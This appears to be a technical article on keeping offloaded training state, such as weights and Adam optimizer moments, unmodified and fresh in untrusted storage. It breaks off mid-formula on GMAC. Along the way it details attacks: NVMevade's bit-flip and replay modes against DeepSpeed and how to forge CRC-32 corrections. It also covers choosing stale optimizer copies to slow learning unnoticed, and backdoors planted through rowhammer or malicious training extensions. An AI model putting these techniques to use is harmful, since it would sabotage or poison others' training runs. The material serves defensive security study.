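# Keeping training state in untrusted storage unmodified and up to date: authentication tags, rollback attacks and the cost to the training loop

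## What training keeps outside trusted memory, and what protecting it means

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, in many small steps. In each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error and computes a gradient, which describes how changing each weight would change the error. A procedure called the optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights. In a model with billions of weights, the weights and the records the optimizer keeps between steps do not fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. Training programs therefore keep some of this data in the host computer's main memory, on solid-state drives or on network storage, and fetch it when a step needs it.

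Anyone who controls untrusted storage can change the training state kept there or return an old copy, and a program that reads its files without checking them will not notice. Most of the remedies come from designers of secure storage and secure processors, who have long worked on the same problem. They use short cryptographic tags to detect modifications, version numbers to detect old copies, and a small protected memory to hold the few values on which the checks depend. The overhead these checks add to training depends on how much data is kept outside trusted memory, how often it moves and who might tamper with it.

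### The training state and its size

The training state is everything a run needs in order to continue: the weights, the optimizer's values, the gradients in use, a step counter, the random seeds and the position in the training data. Its size depends mostly on the optimizer. The usual choice for large language models is Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. If $g$ is a weight's gradient at step $t$, Adam computes

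$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2$$

and then changes the weight $w$ by

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\,\frac{m/(1-\beta_1^t)}{\sqrt{v/(1-\beta_2^t)}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $m$, the first moment, averages recent gradients, and $v$, the second moment, averages their squares. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie just below 1, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

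Most large runs also use mixed precision. The GPU computes with 16-bit numbers because they are fast, while the optimizer updates a second, 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights, because rounding to 16 bits would erase many small updates. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a family of memory-saving methods now common in training software, gives the count that most later work repeats: 2 bytes per parameter for the working weights, 2 for the gradients and 12 for the optimizer, including the master weights.

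| Part | Format | Bytes per parameter | For 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working weights | 16-bit | 2 | 20 GB |
| Gradients | 16-bit | 2 | 20 GB |
| Master weights | 32-bit | 4 | 40 GB |
| First moment | 32-bit | 4 | 40 GB |
| Second moment | 32-bit | 4 | 40 GB |
| Total | | 16 | 160 GB |

A GPU with 80 GB of memory holds half of that. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same convention, item by item. Other published totals differ mostly because they count different things. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) arrives at 20 bytes because it adds a 32-bit copy of the gradients. The training library DeepSpeed can now reduce the total by storing the master weights and both moments in a 16-bit format, which takes about 6 bytes instead of 12. It also supports Muon, a newer optimizer that keeps one moment instead of two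 for the weight matrices it handles.

The step counter, the seeds and the data position take up only a few bytes and are easy to overlook. But the update rule above uses $t$, and the seeds and the position determine which examples come next. If a scheme protects 160 GB of tensors (the arrays that hold weights and gradients) but not these values, an attacker can still alter training by changing them.

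Activations, the intermediate results of each layer, are not training state in the sense used here, because the program discards them at the end of the step and a restarted run computes new ones. They can be large, however, and some systems offload them too. While they are in storage, they need the same protection as training state, because the gradient depends on them.

### One training step with offloading

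Offloading means moving part of the training state out of GPU memory during each step and reading it back when needed. The simpler form uses only host memory. *ZeRO-Offload* (Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2021) divides the work between GPU and CPU according to how the computation scales. The forward and backward passes take work proportional to model size times batch size, so they must stay on the GPU. The optimizer's work grows with model size alone, so the slower CPU can do it. The 16-bit weights remain in GPU memory, while the gradients, master weights and moments are kept in host memory. During the backward pass, the GPU sends each gradient to the host as soon as it is ready. The CPU then applies Adam and copies the new weights back in 16-bit form. For 10 billion parameters, each step moves 20 GB to the host and 20 GB back. Ren and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model this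 way on a single 32 GB GPU, where standard PyTorch ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters.

ZeRO-Infinity goes further and places any part of the state on NVMe drives, which are fast solid-state drives attached to the computer's PCIe bus. Yin and Qian (2025), in *GreedySnake*, lay out the order of events in systems of this type:

1. In the forward pass the GPU takes one layer at a time. It loads the layer's 16-bit weights, computes the output and sends the layer's input out for later use.
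2. In the backward pass it goes through the layers in reverse, loads the weights and the saved input again, recomputes the activations it had discarded, and sends out the gradient. If the program splits a batch into several micro-batches, the GPU first fetches the gradient sum so far and adds to it.
3. In the optimizer step the CPU loads a chunk of gradients, master weights and moments, applies Adam, writes the new master weights and moments back, and converts the weights to 16 bits for the next forward pass. It repeats this until it has gone through every chunk.

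The items stay in untrusted storage for very different lengths of time. A gradient is there only from the backward pass to the optimizer step. An optimizer moment stays there from one optimizer step to the next, nearly a full iteration, which gives an attacker the most time to tamper with it.

Every byte read back from untrusted storage must be checked, so more traffic means more checking. If the whole optimizer state is on drives, each training step reads and writes it once, which for 10 billion parameters means 120 GB in each direction, before gradients. PyTorch's *DeepNVMe*, a report on the DeepSpeed team's drive-access library, gives transfer rates of 10 GB/s for reads and 5 GB/s for writes with four PCIe Gen4 drives, and 48 and 26 GB/s with eight Gen5 drives. At those rates, the reads would take 12 seconds on the Gen4 drives and 2.5 seconds on the Gen5 drives, and the writes would take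 24 and 4.6 seconds. These times are calculated from the transfer rates, not measured in a training step, but a tag computation that can't keep up with tens of gigabytes per second would clearly become the new bottleneck on the faster machine.

Scheduling also affects how much data is loaded. The usual method finishes one micro-batch before starting the next, so it loads all the weights twice per micro-batch. GreedySnake runs each layer on all the micro-batches before moving to the next layer, so it loads the weights only twice per step. With eight micro-batches, it reads every weight 2 times instead of 16, but it moves more activation data. Yin and Qian designed GreedySnake for speed, but a program that checks data on every read would also benefit.

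The slowdown from offloading alone varies widely. Maurya, Rafique and colleagues (2025), in *MLP-Offload*, timed a 20-billion-parameter model on one machine at 0.4 seconds per iteration with everything in GPU memory, 3.7 with the optimizer state in host memory and 67 with it on a local drive. With a 40-billion-parameter model on four H100 GPUs, the optimizer step took 213 of 242 seconds, and in their drive-offloaded runs drive access took up nearly all of that step. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports a much smaller slowdown for its own system, SlideFormer, which lost 30–50% of its throughput in exchange for using 60–80% less host memory. The baselines differ, since SlideFormer already works out of host memory before it uses drives. A percentage slowdown from a security check is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how slow the unprotected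 run was.

Laboratories offload training state to drives mostly because they have too few GPUs to hold it. A laboratory with enough GPUs can spread the state across their memories, so it needs no drive during a step, though it still writes checkpoints.

### How current frameworks do it

DeepSpeed remains the main way to move training state to drives. Its configuration has separate settings for parameters and optimizer state, and each accepts "cpu" or "nvme" as the destination. The "nvme" option requires ZeRO stage 3, which divides weights, gradients and optimizer state among all the GPUs. The optimizer runs on the CPU whichever destination the user picks. By default, DeepSpeed processes parameters in groups of up to a billion, so a single 32-bit optimizer moment moves in pieces of up to 4 GB.

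The data goes to an ordinary directory on the drive. In DeepSpeed's *DeepNVMe* tutorial, the library writes a tensor of 1,073,741,824 bytes to a file of exactly the same size, so the file holds only the tensor's values, with no tag or version number. Reads and writes can run in the background during other computation, but the program must wait for a transfer to finish before it uses the data. A security check has to run after the data arrives and before the optimizer uses it.

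Maurya and colleagues note that PyTorch's own sharding system, FSDP, offloads only to host memory, while Colossal-AI, like DeepSpeed, can also use drives. NVIDIA's *CPU Offloading* guide for its Megatron Bridge library describes separate controls for offloading optimizer state and activations to host memory. PyTorch's *SuperOffload*, an option in DeepSpeed since version 0.18.0, is a faster host-memory scheme for chips that closely integrate a CPU and a GPU. MLP-Offload adds a computing center's shared network file system as an extra storage tier, because that system is mostly idle during training. This adds bandwidth but also sends live optimizer state across a network to machines shared with other users.

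### Scratch data, checkpoints and datasets

Offloaded state is scratch data. The program rewrites most of it in every step, and nobody needs it after the run ends. Two other kinds of data often share the same hardware but need different protection.

A checkpoint is a copy of the training state that the program saves at intervals, so that a run can restart even after the process that wrote it has ended. (The literature also uses "activation checkpoints" for the saved layer inputs in the walk-through above, which last less than a step.) Training datasets are the third kind of data kept outside trusted memory. A digest is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from the data without a key. Because a run mostly reads its datasets, a digest that someone trustworthy recorded at the start stays valid for the whole run. Old versions are a problem only if the dataset changes.

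Operators may or may not keep the three on separate drives. *Bandwidth Characterization of DeepSpeed on Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Hanindhito, Patel and John, 2024), a performance study, used two drives in each test machine for scratch data and a third for the operating system and datasets. The DeepSpeed team uses the same library and the same kind of local drive for both offloading and fast checkpoints.

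### Integrity and freshness

*Hazel* (Chrapek, Orenbach and colleagues, 2025), which describes a secure storage system for networked drives, defines integrity as data being unmodified and freshness as data not being outdated. More precisely, training state has integrity if the data read from a location was written there by the training program, and it is fresh if that data is the latest version the program wrote there.

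Suppose the program attaches an authentication tag to each chunk. The tag is a short value that the program computes from the data with a secret key, and nobody without the key can forge it. After step 100, a master weight in one chunk is 0.50, and the program writes the chunk with its tag. After step 101, the weight is 0.48, and the program overwrites both the chunk and the tag. If an attacker changes 0.48 to 0.55, the program detects the change because the tag no longer matches. But an attacker who copied the chunk and its tag after step 100 can restore both. At step 102, the program reads 0.50, recomputes the tag and finds that it matches. Integrity holds because the program did write 0.50 to that place, but the chunk is missing the update from step 101.

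Up-to-date data is necessarily unmodified, because it is the latest version the program wrote. Some would call swapping in an older version a breach of integrity in a wider sense. Chrapek and colleagues say that it breaks integrity indirectly and that simple hashing cannot detect it.

A replay attack returns an earlier, validly written version of a stored item. A rollback attack does this to the whole saved state, usually across a crash or restart. A rollback can be harder to detect because all the restored data comes from the same point in training and is consistent, whereas replaying one chunk of optimizer moments pairs it with weights from a later step.

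Weights are fresh if storage returns what the program last wrote, even if the program uses old weights by design. For example, Ren and colleagues proposed a mode in which the GPU computes with weights one update behind, so that the CPU and GPU can work at the same time. They found no loss of accuracy when they switched it on after a few dozen steps, though DeepSpeed later dropped the mode over model inconsistencies, according to Maurya and colleagues. The latest state can also contain values from different steps. GreedySnake starts the next forward pass while part of the optimizer step is still running, so some chunks already belong to the new step and others to the old. A freshness check therefore has to track each item separately or take the schedule into account.

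While the program runs, it can keep data in trusted memory that identifies the current version of every item, such as a list of digests, a set of version numbers or the top value of a Merkle tree (a tree of hashes). This gives online freshness. A crash erases that memory. Suppose a run saved checkpoints at steps 4,000 and 5,000 and then died, and the storage operator presents the one from step 4,000 as the newest. Every tag in it is valid, and the restarted program has no record of the newer one. Offline freshness, the ability to recognize the newest state after a restart, requires a value that survives the restart and is stored where the attacker cannot roll it back. Hazel's design assumes a small trusted non-volatile memory for this. Checkpoints need offline freshness, but online freshness is usually enough for scratch files, because a run that restarts from a checkpoint can write them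 again.

### Four attackers, and what each leaves trustworthy

Trusted memory is memory that a given attacker can neither change nor roll back, so which memory is trusted depends on the attacker.

The weakest of the four is an ordinary process on the same machine that can write to the offload directory, because it either runs under the same account or has bypassed the file permissions. It can alter or swap files between training steps. The operating system keeps it out of the training program's memory, at least where the system also stops one process from debugging another. Host memory and GPU memory then both count as trusted, so a list of digests in host memory is safe. NVMevade, a demonstrated attack on offloaded files, needs no more access than this.

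A privileged host operator, either an administrator or an intruder with the same rights, can do much more. They can read and write the training program's memory, take keys out of it and replace the program. Host memory is then untrusted, including everything ZeRO-Offload puts there. The usual defense is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that protects running code from the machine's operator. In a procedure called attestation, the hardware can also prove to a remote user which code it has loaded, and the user hands over keys only after checking that proof. Only memory inside the TEE is then trusted. This includes GPU memory only if the GPU has its own TEE and a protected link to the CPU's. The TEE does not protect data that the program writes to a drive.

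The third attacker is in the storage device or on the network that leads to it. A modern NVMe drive has its own multi-core processor and firmware, and compromised firmware can return any data the drive has ever held. File permissions and an uncompromised operating system can't prevent this, because the tampering happens at a lower level. As Chrapek and colleagues point out, an encrypted connection protects data in transit but not on the drive. The ordinary disk encryption that cloud providers offer keeps data confidential but doesn't guarantee its integrity or freshness. Host memory can still be trusted, but only if the hardware confines each drive to the buffers meant for it, because drives write directly into host memory.

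An attacker with physical access to the memory bus, the wiring between a processor and its memory chips, leaves the least memory that can be trusted. *TensorTEE* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated design for secure training on a CPU and an accelerator in which only the processor chips and their on-chip caches are trusted. The assumed attacker controls the operating system and can read the bus, alter signals on it or replay old ones. Host memory and the accelerator's external memory are therefore both untrusted storage, and almost all of the 160 GB in the earlier example lies outside trusted memory even if no drive is involved.

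Real threat models combine these positions. Hazel assumes hostile administrators, hostile networks and untrusted drives, but trusts the TEE itself. Both Hazel and TensorTEE exclude denial of service and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from timing or power use. Denial of service is hard to defend against because whoever owns the drive can always erase it. Tags and version numbers can make a training program stop before it uses bad data, but they cannot restore the good data.

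## How altered or stale state misleads training

The direct evidence on tampering with offloaded training state comes from NVMevade, an attack on DeepSpeed that Torsten Krauß, Götz and Dmitrienko presented in September 2023 at ESORICS, a European computer security conference. Krauß's research group, the Secure Software Systems Group, wrote in a short notice on the talk that the attack could produce a worse model or a longer training run (*ESORICS 2023 conference in The Hague*, 2023). The attack is untargeted, meaning it does general damage rather than teaching the model a particular behavior. The NVMevade experiments leave some questions open, such as how much harm a well-chosen old copy of the state could do. Adam's equations and research on faulty hardware help with these.

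### The three modes of NVMevade

The attacker in NVMevade is the weakest of the four described above, an ordinary process that has bypassed the file permissions. Krauß and colleagues scanned the drive and confirmed that DeepSpeed stores weights, optimizer state and gradients there.

Two of the attack's modes flip bits in all three kinds of data at once. In mode 1 the attacker flips bits without restriction, and training soon breaks down. In mode 2 the attacker tunes the flips to do significant damage but rarely cause the numerical overflows that would end the run. Training then finishes but produces a worse model. Mode 3 is a replay attack on whole files.

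DeepSpeed's only defense against these attacks was a basic comparison of file sizes. Flipping bits in a file doesn't change its size, and an old version of the same tensor normally has the right size too. Krauß and colleagues noted that an attacker could cut or pad a file of the wrong size, but their experiments never required it.

### How corrupted gradients abort a run

Mode 1 exploits a safeguard in 16-bit training. The 16-bit format FP16 cannot represent numbers above 65,504 or positive numbers below about 0.00000006. Many gradients are smaller than this lower limit and would round to zero. The training program therefore multiplies the loss by a large scale factor before the backward pass, which enlarges every gradient by the same factor. It then divides the gradients by that factor before the optimizer uses them. If the factor is too large, some gradients overflow to infinity, so DeepSpeed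 adjusts the factor during training to avoid this.

With corrupted data on the drive, the adjustment goes wrong as follows:

1. The attacker flips bits in a stored gradient or optimizer value. If the flip hits the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number smaller than 1, it multiplies the number by $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$.
2. The gradients overflow. A corrupted optimizer value can cause this indirectly, because an enormous first moment moves its weight to an enormous value, which makes the next forward and backward pass overflow.
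3. DeepSpeed treats the overflow as a sign that the scale factor is too large. It skips the optimizer step, so the work on that batch is lost, and halves the factor.
4. The attacker corrupts the data again. A smaller factor does not help, because the factor did not cause the overflow.
5. When the factor reaches its configured minimum, DeepSpeed raises an exception and the process ends.

A factor of 65,536 falls to 1 after 16 halvings. In the NVMevade experiments, the exception typically came within a few steps of malicious overflows. Gradients and optimizer state were the most damaging targets. The experiments ended when training stopped, but Krauß and colleagues point out that a production system might load a checkpoint and continue automatically. An attacker who strikes again after each restart could make the run repeat the same stretch of training, wasting GPU time. In training with formal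 privacy limits, this could also exhaust the privacy budget.

This way of aborting a run depends on FP16. Many runs now use bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which has the same exponent range as 32-bit numbers and usually needs no loss scaling. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao injected hardware faults into bfloat16 training in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) and found that extreme gradients still do harm. Their runs used gradient clipping, which shrinks all gradients by a common factor when their norm (overall size) exceeds a limit. If a single fault makes the norm infinite, that factor becomes zero, so every gradient in the batch is lost and the optimizer takes a step on its momentum alone, in a direction that may be out of date. Without clipping, one corrupted gradient drove Adam's second moment to infinity. Adam divides by the square root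 of that moment, so the affected weights stopped changing and training stalled.

A finite error in a stored second moment can do nearly the same. If a bit flip multiplies $v$ by $2^{128}$, the weight practically stops moving, and $v$ returns to normal at a rate set by $\beta_2$. With $\beta_2=0.999$ the excess takes about 89,000 steps to shrink to the size of the correct value, and with $\beta_2=0.95$ about 1,700. These numbers come from the update rule, not from an experiment. The damage could easily escape notice because the weight stays where it is and nothing overflows.

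### Where the 182% comes from

NVMevade's best-known result is a stealthy 182% increase in training time. A run planned for 10 days would take about 28, and whoever rents the GPUs would pay for almost three times as many hours.

The figure most likely comes from the replay mode. Krauß and colleagues report that replay also affects model performance, but too slightly for them to detect in their experiments, so its main effect must be something else. To judge stealth, they compared the console output of an attacked run with that of a normal run. Only the timestamps differed, along with minimal changes in the loss, as happens between any two runs. Bit flips that wasted time through overflows would have been more visible in the output, since DeepSpeed normally logs the steps it skips.

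Training probably slowed down because each step took longer. If replay had instead undone so much progress that the model needed nearly three times as many steps, the loss values in the logs would have looked different. To replay a file, the attacker has to copy it and later write it back, which competes with DeepSpeed's own reads and writes on a drive whose speed already limits the training step.

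If that explanation is right, tags and version numbers would reveal the old data, but any process that keeps the drive busy could still slow the run without changing any training files. Preventing that requires limiting how much drive bandwidth other processes can use.

### What replay does to Adam

Replay can still do harm, even though it had little effect on quality in these experiments. The harm depends on which file the attacker restores, how old the copy is and how often they restore it. To estimate the orders of magnitude, suppose one weight has had the same positive gradient $g$ for so long that its first moment $m$ is $g$, its second moment $v$ is $g^2$, and the corrections $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$ are practically 1. If $\epsilon$ is also negligible, each normal step moves the weight by $\alpha$. All the figures in this part are calculated for that case, not measured in an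 attack.

**Old master weights.** Suppose the attacker saves the master weights of one tensor at step 1,000 and restores them before every later optimizer step. Each time, Adam moves the old weight by $\alpha$ and writes the result, which the attacker then replaces with the old weight. The weight never gets more than one update away from its value at step 1,000, while the rest of the model continues to train. Restoring a copy only once does much less damage. If the copy is $k$ steps old, the weight loses $k$ updates, and nobody would notice the loss of a single update in a run of many thousands.

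The optimizer makes new 16-bit working weights from the master weights in every step, so a single old copy spoils the gradient of only one batch. If the attacker supplies the same old copy each time, however, the gradient is always computed with that tensor's old values, and the master weights drift without the feedback that normally corrects them.

**An empty second moment.** Both moments are zero when training begins. If the program writes this initial state to the drive, an all-zero file is a genuine earlier version, and a tag without a version number would accept it. Suppose the attacker restores it late in training and leaves the first moment alone. In the next step Adam computes $v=(1-\beta_2)g^2$, and the weight moves by

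$$\alpha\,\frac{g}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)\,g^2}}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2}}.$$

For $\beta_2=0.999$, the value Altenbernd and colleagues used, the update is about 32 times its normal size. For 0.95, the value used in the *TrainSDC* training runs (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), it is about 4.5 times. At the real start of training, Adam avoids this jump by dividing $v$ by $1-\beta_2^t$, which equals $1-\beta_2$ in the first step and cancels the shortfall exactly. Late in training, the step counter $t$ is large, so the divisor is close to 1 and the correction has almost no effect.

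The effect also lasts beyond one step, because after $k$ steps $v$ has recovered only to $(1-\beta_2^k)g^2$. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the first ten steps after the replay move the weight as far as about 159 normal steps would.

Other combinations give smaller factors, and some of them slow the weight down:

| What the attacker resets late in training | Next update, $\beta_2=0.999$ | Next update, $\beta_2=0.95$ |
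|---|---|---|
| Second moment | 32 times normal | 4.5 times normal |
| Both moments | 3.2 times | 0.45 times |
| First moment | 0.1 times | 0.1 times |
| Step counter, with both moments intact | 0.32 times | 2.2 times |

The table assumes $\beta_1=0.9$ and counts the first step after a step-counter reset as step 1. If both moments are reset, the first moment recovers much faster than the second when $\beta_2$ is 0.999, so the update grows to a peak of about 6.6 times its normal size at the twelfth step. With $\beta_2=0.95$, the update never exceeds 1.1 times normal, which makes this kind of replay fairly mild.

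Real gradients vary from batch to batch, which makes the jump after a reset of the second moment less predictable. The jump is larger than in the table if the weight's current gradient is unusually small, and smaller if it is unusually large. It is largest when the weight has no gradient in that step, as happens in the embedding of a word that the batch does not contain. The second moment then stays at zero, and Adam divides by $\epsilon$ alone. With $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and a first moment of $10^{-5}$, the weight moves by $1{,}000\,\alpha$.

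Old copies that are not empty often make updates too small instead, because gradients tend to be larger early in training. If gradients were ten times as large when the copy was saved, the old second moment is 100 times too big and the next update shrinks to a tenth of its correct size. At $\beta_2=0.999$, the excess takes roughly 4,600 steps to fall to the size of the correct value. An attacker who wants to slow learning unnoticed would therefore choose a different copy from one who wants visible damage.

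### Corruption by accident

Faulty chips sometimes compute wrong results without reporting an error. This is called silent data corruption, and several groups have studied it in language-model training since 2025. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six unplanned interruptions that Meta attributed to it during 54 days of pretraining, and Google's estimate that it affected Gemini's training every week or two.

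Ma and colleagues took 15 machines that a cloud provider had removed from service for computing wrong results and paired each with a healthy machine. They trained identical models on both, using a compiler that made the calculations exactly repeatable, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. The errors in the gradients were small, at worst 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient. In pretraining, the loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on its healthy counterpart, but the weights drifted apart. One machine computed correctly until step 450, and then its model quickly began to diverge too.

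So the loss curve did not reveal the problem in any of the pretraining runs. It is less clear how much the drift harmed the models. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on question-answering tasks, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the one from a healthy machine, and their answers differed from that model's no more than a change of random seed would cause. On some machines, though, the loss suddenly spiked, and in one run this happened too close to the end for training to recover. The resulting model scored zero on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

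Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on a single GPU while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Only flips in a number's exponent, not in its sign or fractional digits, noticeably affected the loss. Faults in the backward pass did far more harm than faults in the forward pass. When faults lasting one to five steps occurred about every 100 steps, the smallest model's loss after 10,000 steps was 3.61 instead of 3.50. On average, each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps. The researchers intentionally made faults much more frequent than they are in real data centers.

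Corruption that barely changes the loss can still do lasting damage. Xia and colleagues flipped bits in the outputs of different parts of a transformer, the standard architecture of language models. Faults in the queries and keys, which determine how much weight the model gives each earlier word, barely moved the loss when they occurred but caused the largest deviations at the end of training. Faults in most other parts of the forward pass caused an obvious jump in the loss that later faded. In models with about 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters, corrupting 10 numbers per injection left the unprotected models measurably worse, and corrupting 100,000 made training diverge. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would prefer small changes, as in NVMevade's mode 2.

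Such faults are also hard to find in production. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, found that many devices pass general stress tests and then fail on particular training data. The engineers diagnosed them by rerunning the exact workload with the data that had triggered the failure, and dealt with 40 incidents this way. Lei, Zheng and colleagues, also at ByteDance, developed a system that looks for corruption during training, because offline tests and earlier online methods were too slow or too inaccurate (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, 2026).

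It is uncertain how much of this carries over to tampered storage, since these experiments corrupted calculations, not files. Xia and colleagues left weights, optimizer state and stored data unmodified. They argue that storage faults are generally easier to detect because storage systems use error-correcting codes and integrity checks. That is a fair point about accidental faults, but not about deliberate changes. When an attacker writes to a file, the drive computes a new error-correcting code for the altered data, so the file passes the drive's own check.

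Several remedies for faulty chips would also miss an altered weight. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a suspicious training step, and Xia and colleagues compute queries and keys twice and compare the results. Both methods find errors that differ from one calculation to the next. If the program reads the same altered weight both times, it gets the same wrong answer, so the results match and the error goes undetected.

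Monitoring the size of the updates is more promising, at least for some attacks. Altenbernd and colleagues raise an alarm when it changes abruptly, which slows training by roughly 1%. In their tests, this caught harmful faults well enough that repeating the flagged steps brought the loss back to normal. A reset second moment would also make the updates jump, but their final rule gives little weight to a jump unless the gradient norm rises at the same time, and in a replay the gradient can be normal. Old master weights would be even harder to detect, because Adam still computes updates of the usual size and the replay only erases their effect on the weights.

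### Targeted attacks

In 2023 Krauß, Götz and Dmitrienko knew of no targeted attack through offloaded data, though they thought someone might develop one and expected their defense, NVMensure, to stop it. A targeted attack might, for example, plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. This is much harder than causing general damage, because the attacker has to find alterations that produce the behavior while the model's weights keep changing, and the behavior has to survive further training.

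Later research has planted backdoors by tampering with main memory. Cai, Zhang and Yao (2022) investigated whether memory faults during training could do this by corrupting the intermediate results of image models. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues then planted a backdoor by changing a model's weights while the victim fine-tuned it. They used rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by accessing neighboring cells very frequently. Between 11 and 49 flipped bits were enough, and the trigger worked in 97.8% of cases on average, while accuracy on normal images fell by only 0.1% on average. The attacker repeated the changes at several points in the run so that training would not erase them.

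Some conditions favored the attacker. The victims were image classifiers that ran on CPUs, and the attacker knew which public model the victim had started from and had a small part of the training data. The experiments include no comparable result for a large language model or for files on a drive. Still, a process that can write to an offload directory can change a weight much more easily than an attacker using rowhammer, which can flip only certain bits and requires careful control over where the data sits in memory. The main obstacle to a targeted attack on offloaded files would therefore be working out which changes survive training in a large language model, rather than gaining access to the weights.

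Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, instead attacked through the software that runs the training. They hid the attack in a third-party extension of the kind users install to speed up training. In the training software they tested, such an extension can change gradients and weights between the backward pass and the optimizer step. A single manipulated training image would normally have almost no influence on the model, but the extension recognizes the image and strengthens its effect, which gave the backdoor a success rate of over 97% on three standard image datasets. Protecting the drive would not help, because the extension changes the values inside the training program, which would then store them with a valid tag.

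## Authentication tags: detecting modified data

To detect tampering, the training program computes a short check value from each chunk of data before writing it to storage, and compares that value with a new one when the chunk comes back:

1. While the chunk is still in trusted memory, the program computes the check value.
2. It writes the chunk to the drive and stores the check value, either in trusted memory or on the drive beside the chunk.
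3. When it needs the chunk again, it reads it into a buffer in trusted memory and waits for the transfer to finish.
4. It recomputes the check value from the buffer and compares it with the stored one.
5. If they match, the optimizer uses the buffer. If they differ, the program stops before any number in the chunk can affect the weights.

The program must use the same copy of the data that it checked. If it checked the file and then read it again, an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. The optimizer also can't start on the beginning of a chunk while the rest is still arriving, because one tag covers the whole chunk, which can be 4 GB in DeepSpeed. A program that computes a tag for each smaller piece can start sooner, but it has more tags to store and look up.

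An attacker who controls the drive can replace both the data and any check value stored beside it, so the check value detects tampering only if computing it requires a secret key. If the check value is kept in trusted memory, a function without a key can be enough, provided the attacker can't produce different data with the same value.

### Checksums and digests

The simplest check is parity, which combines all the bytes of a chunk into one byte with exclusive-or (XOR, bitwise addition without carrying). It detects a single flipped bit but misses two flips at the same bit position in different bytes, because they cancel out. CRC-32 is much better at finding accidental damage. It treats the data as a polynomial with binary coefficients, divides it by a fixed polynomial of degree 32 and keeps the 32-bit remainder. It detects any burst of errors up to 32 bits long and misses completely random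 corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases.

An attacker can defeat CRC-32 because the remainder is linear. If $x$ is the original data and $d$ marks the bits that the attacker flips, then

$$\mathrm{CRC}(x\oplus d)=\mathrm{CRC}(x)\oplus R(d),$$

where $R(d)$ is the remainder of $d$ alone. Any $d$ that is a multiple of the fixed polynomial has a remainder of zero and leaves the CRC unchanged. The polynomial is public, so the attacker can change whichever weights they like and then calculate the correction. Adjusting any 32 consecutive bits is enough, which ruins one or two other weights. To hide the correction, the attacker could instead spread it over the lowest bits of about 40 weights, each of which would change by at most one part in 8 million. Keeping the CRC in trusted memory doesn't help, because the attacker never needs to see or change it.

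Cryptographic hash functions such as MD5, SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 have no such simple structure. Changing one input bit changes about half the bits of the digest in an unpredictable way. BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 are newer and designed for speed, and BLAKE3 can hash many parts of a file in parallel. Chrapek and colleagues used BLAKE3 for the hash tree in their prototype of Hazel.

MD5 still protects offloaded tensors, even though researchers can produce collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same digest, within seconds on an ordinary computer. To produce a collision this way, the attacker must choose both inputs. The training program has already computed the offloaded tensor and stored its digest in trusted memory, so the attacker would have to find different data that matches this particular digest. Trial and error would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, and no published shortcut makes the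 search practical. NVMensure, the defense for DeepSpeed's offloaded files, offers MD5 as an option.

An outsider who supplies a dataset or pretrained checkpoint could prepare a harmless file and a poisoned one with the same MD5 digest, wait until someone trustworthy has recorded the harmless file's digest, and then swap the two. SHA-256, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 have no known practical collision attacks, so they are better choices for any file an attacker may have helped to create.

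### Keyed tags and authenticated encryption

An authentication tag is the output of a message authentication code (MAC), a function of the data and a secret key. The program can store the tag on the drive beside the data. Only the key and whatever identifies the current version have to stay in trusted memory.

It might seem enough to hash the key followed by the data. With MD5 and SHA-256 this is unsafe, because the digest is the function's complete internal state after the last block. Someone who knows the digest can continue the calculation from there and obtain a valid value for the original data with more data appended, all without the key. HMAC, the usual way to build a MAC from a hash function $H$, prevents this by hashing twice:

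$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K,M)=H\big((K\oplus \mathit{opad})\,\|\,H((K\oplus \mathit{ipad})\,\|\,M)\big).$$

Here $M$ is the message, $\|$ joins two strings, and *ipad* and *opad* are fixed patterns that make the inner and outer keys different. HMAC adds zeros to the end of a short key to fill a block. Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk proposed the method in 1996, and the internet specification, Krawczyk's *HMAC* (1997), named MD5 and SHA-1 as suitable hash functions. A draft standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST's *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2024), allows only SHA-3 and the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256. HMAC doesn't depend on collision resistance, however, according to guidance from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI that Quarkslab reproduces. BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 have their own keyed modes and don't need HMAC.

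GMAC works differently and is usually faster on processors with built-in support for AES, the standard block cipher. It is the tag-only version of Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), which Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specifies for NIST. The program divides its input into 16-byte blocks $X_1,\dots,X_n$, the last of which records the lengths of the other inputs, and computes

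$$T=X_1H^{n}\oplus X_2H^{n-1}\oplus\dots\oplus X_nH\oplus E_K(N).$$

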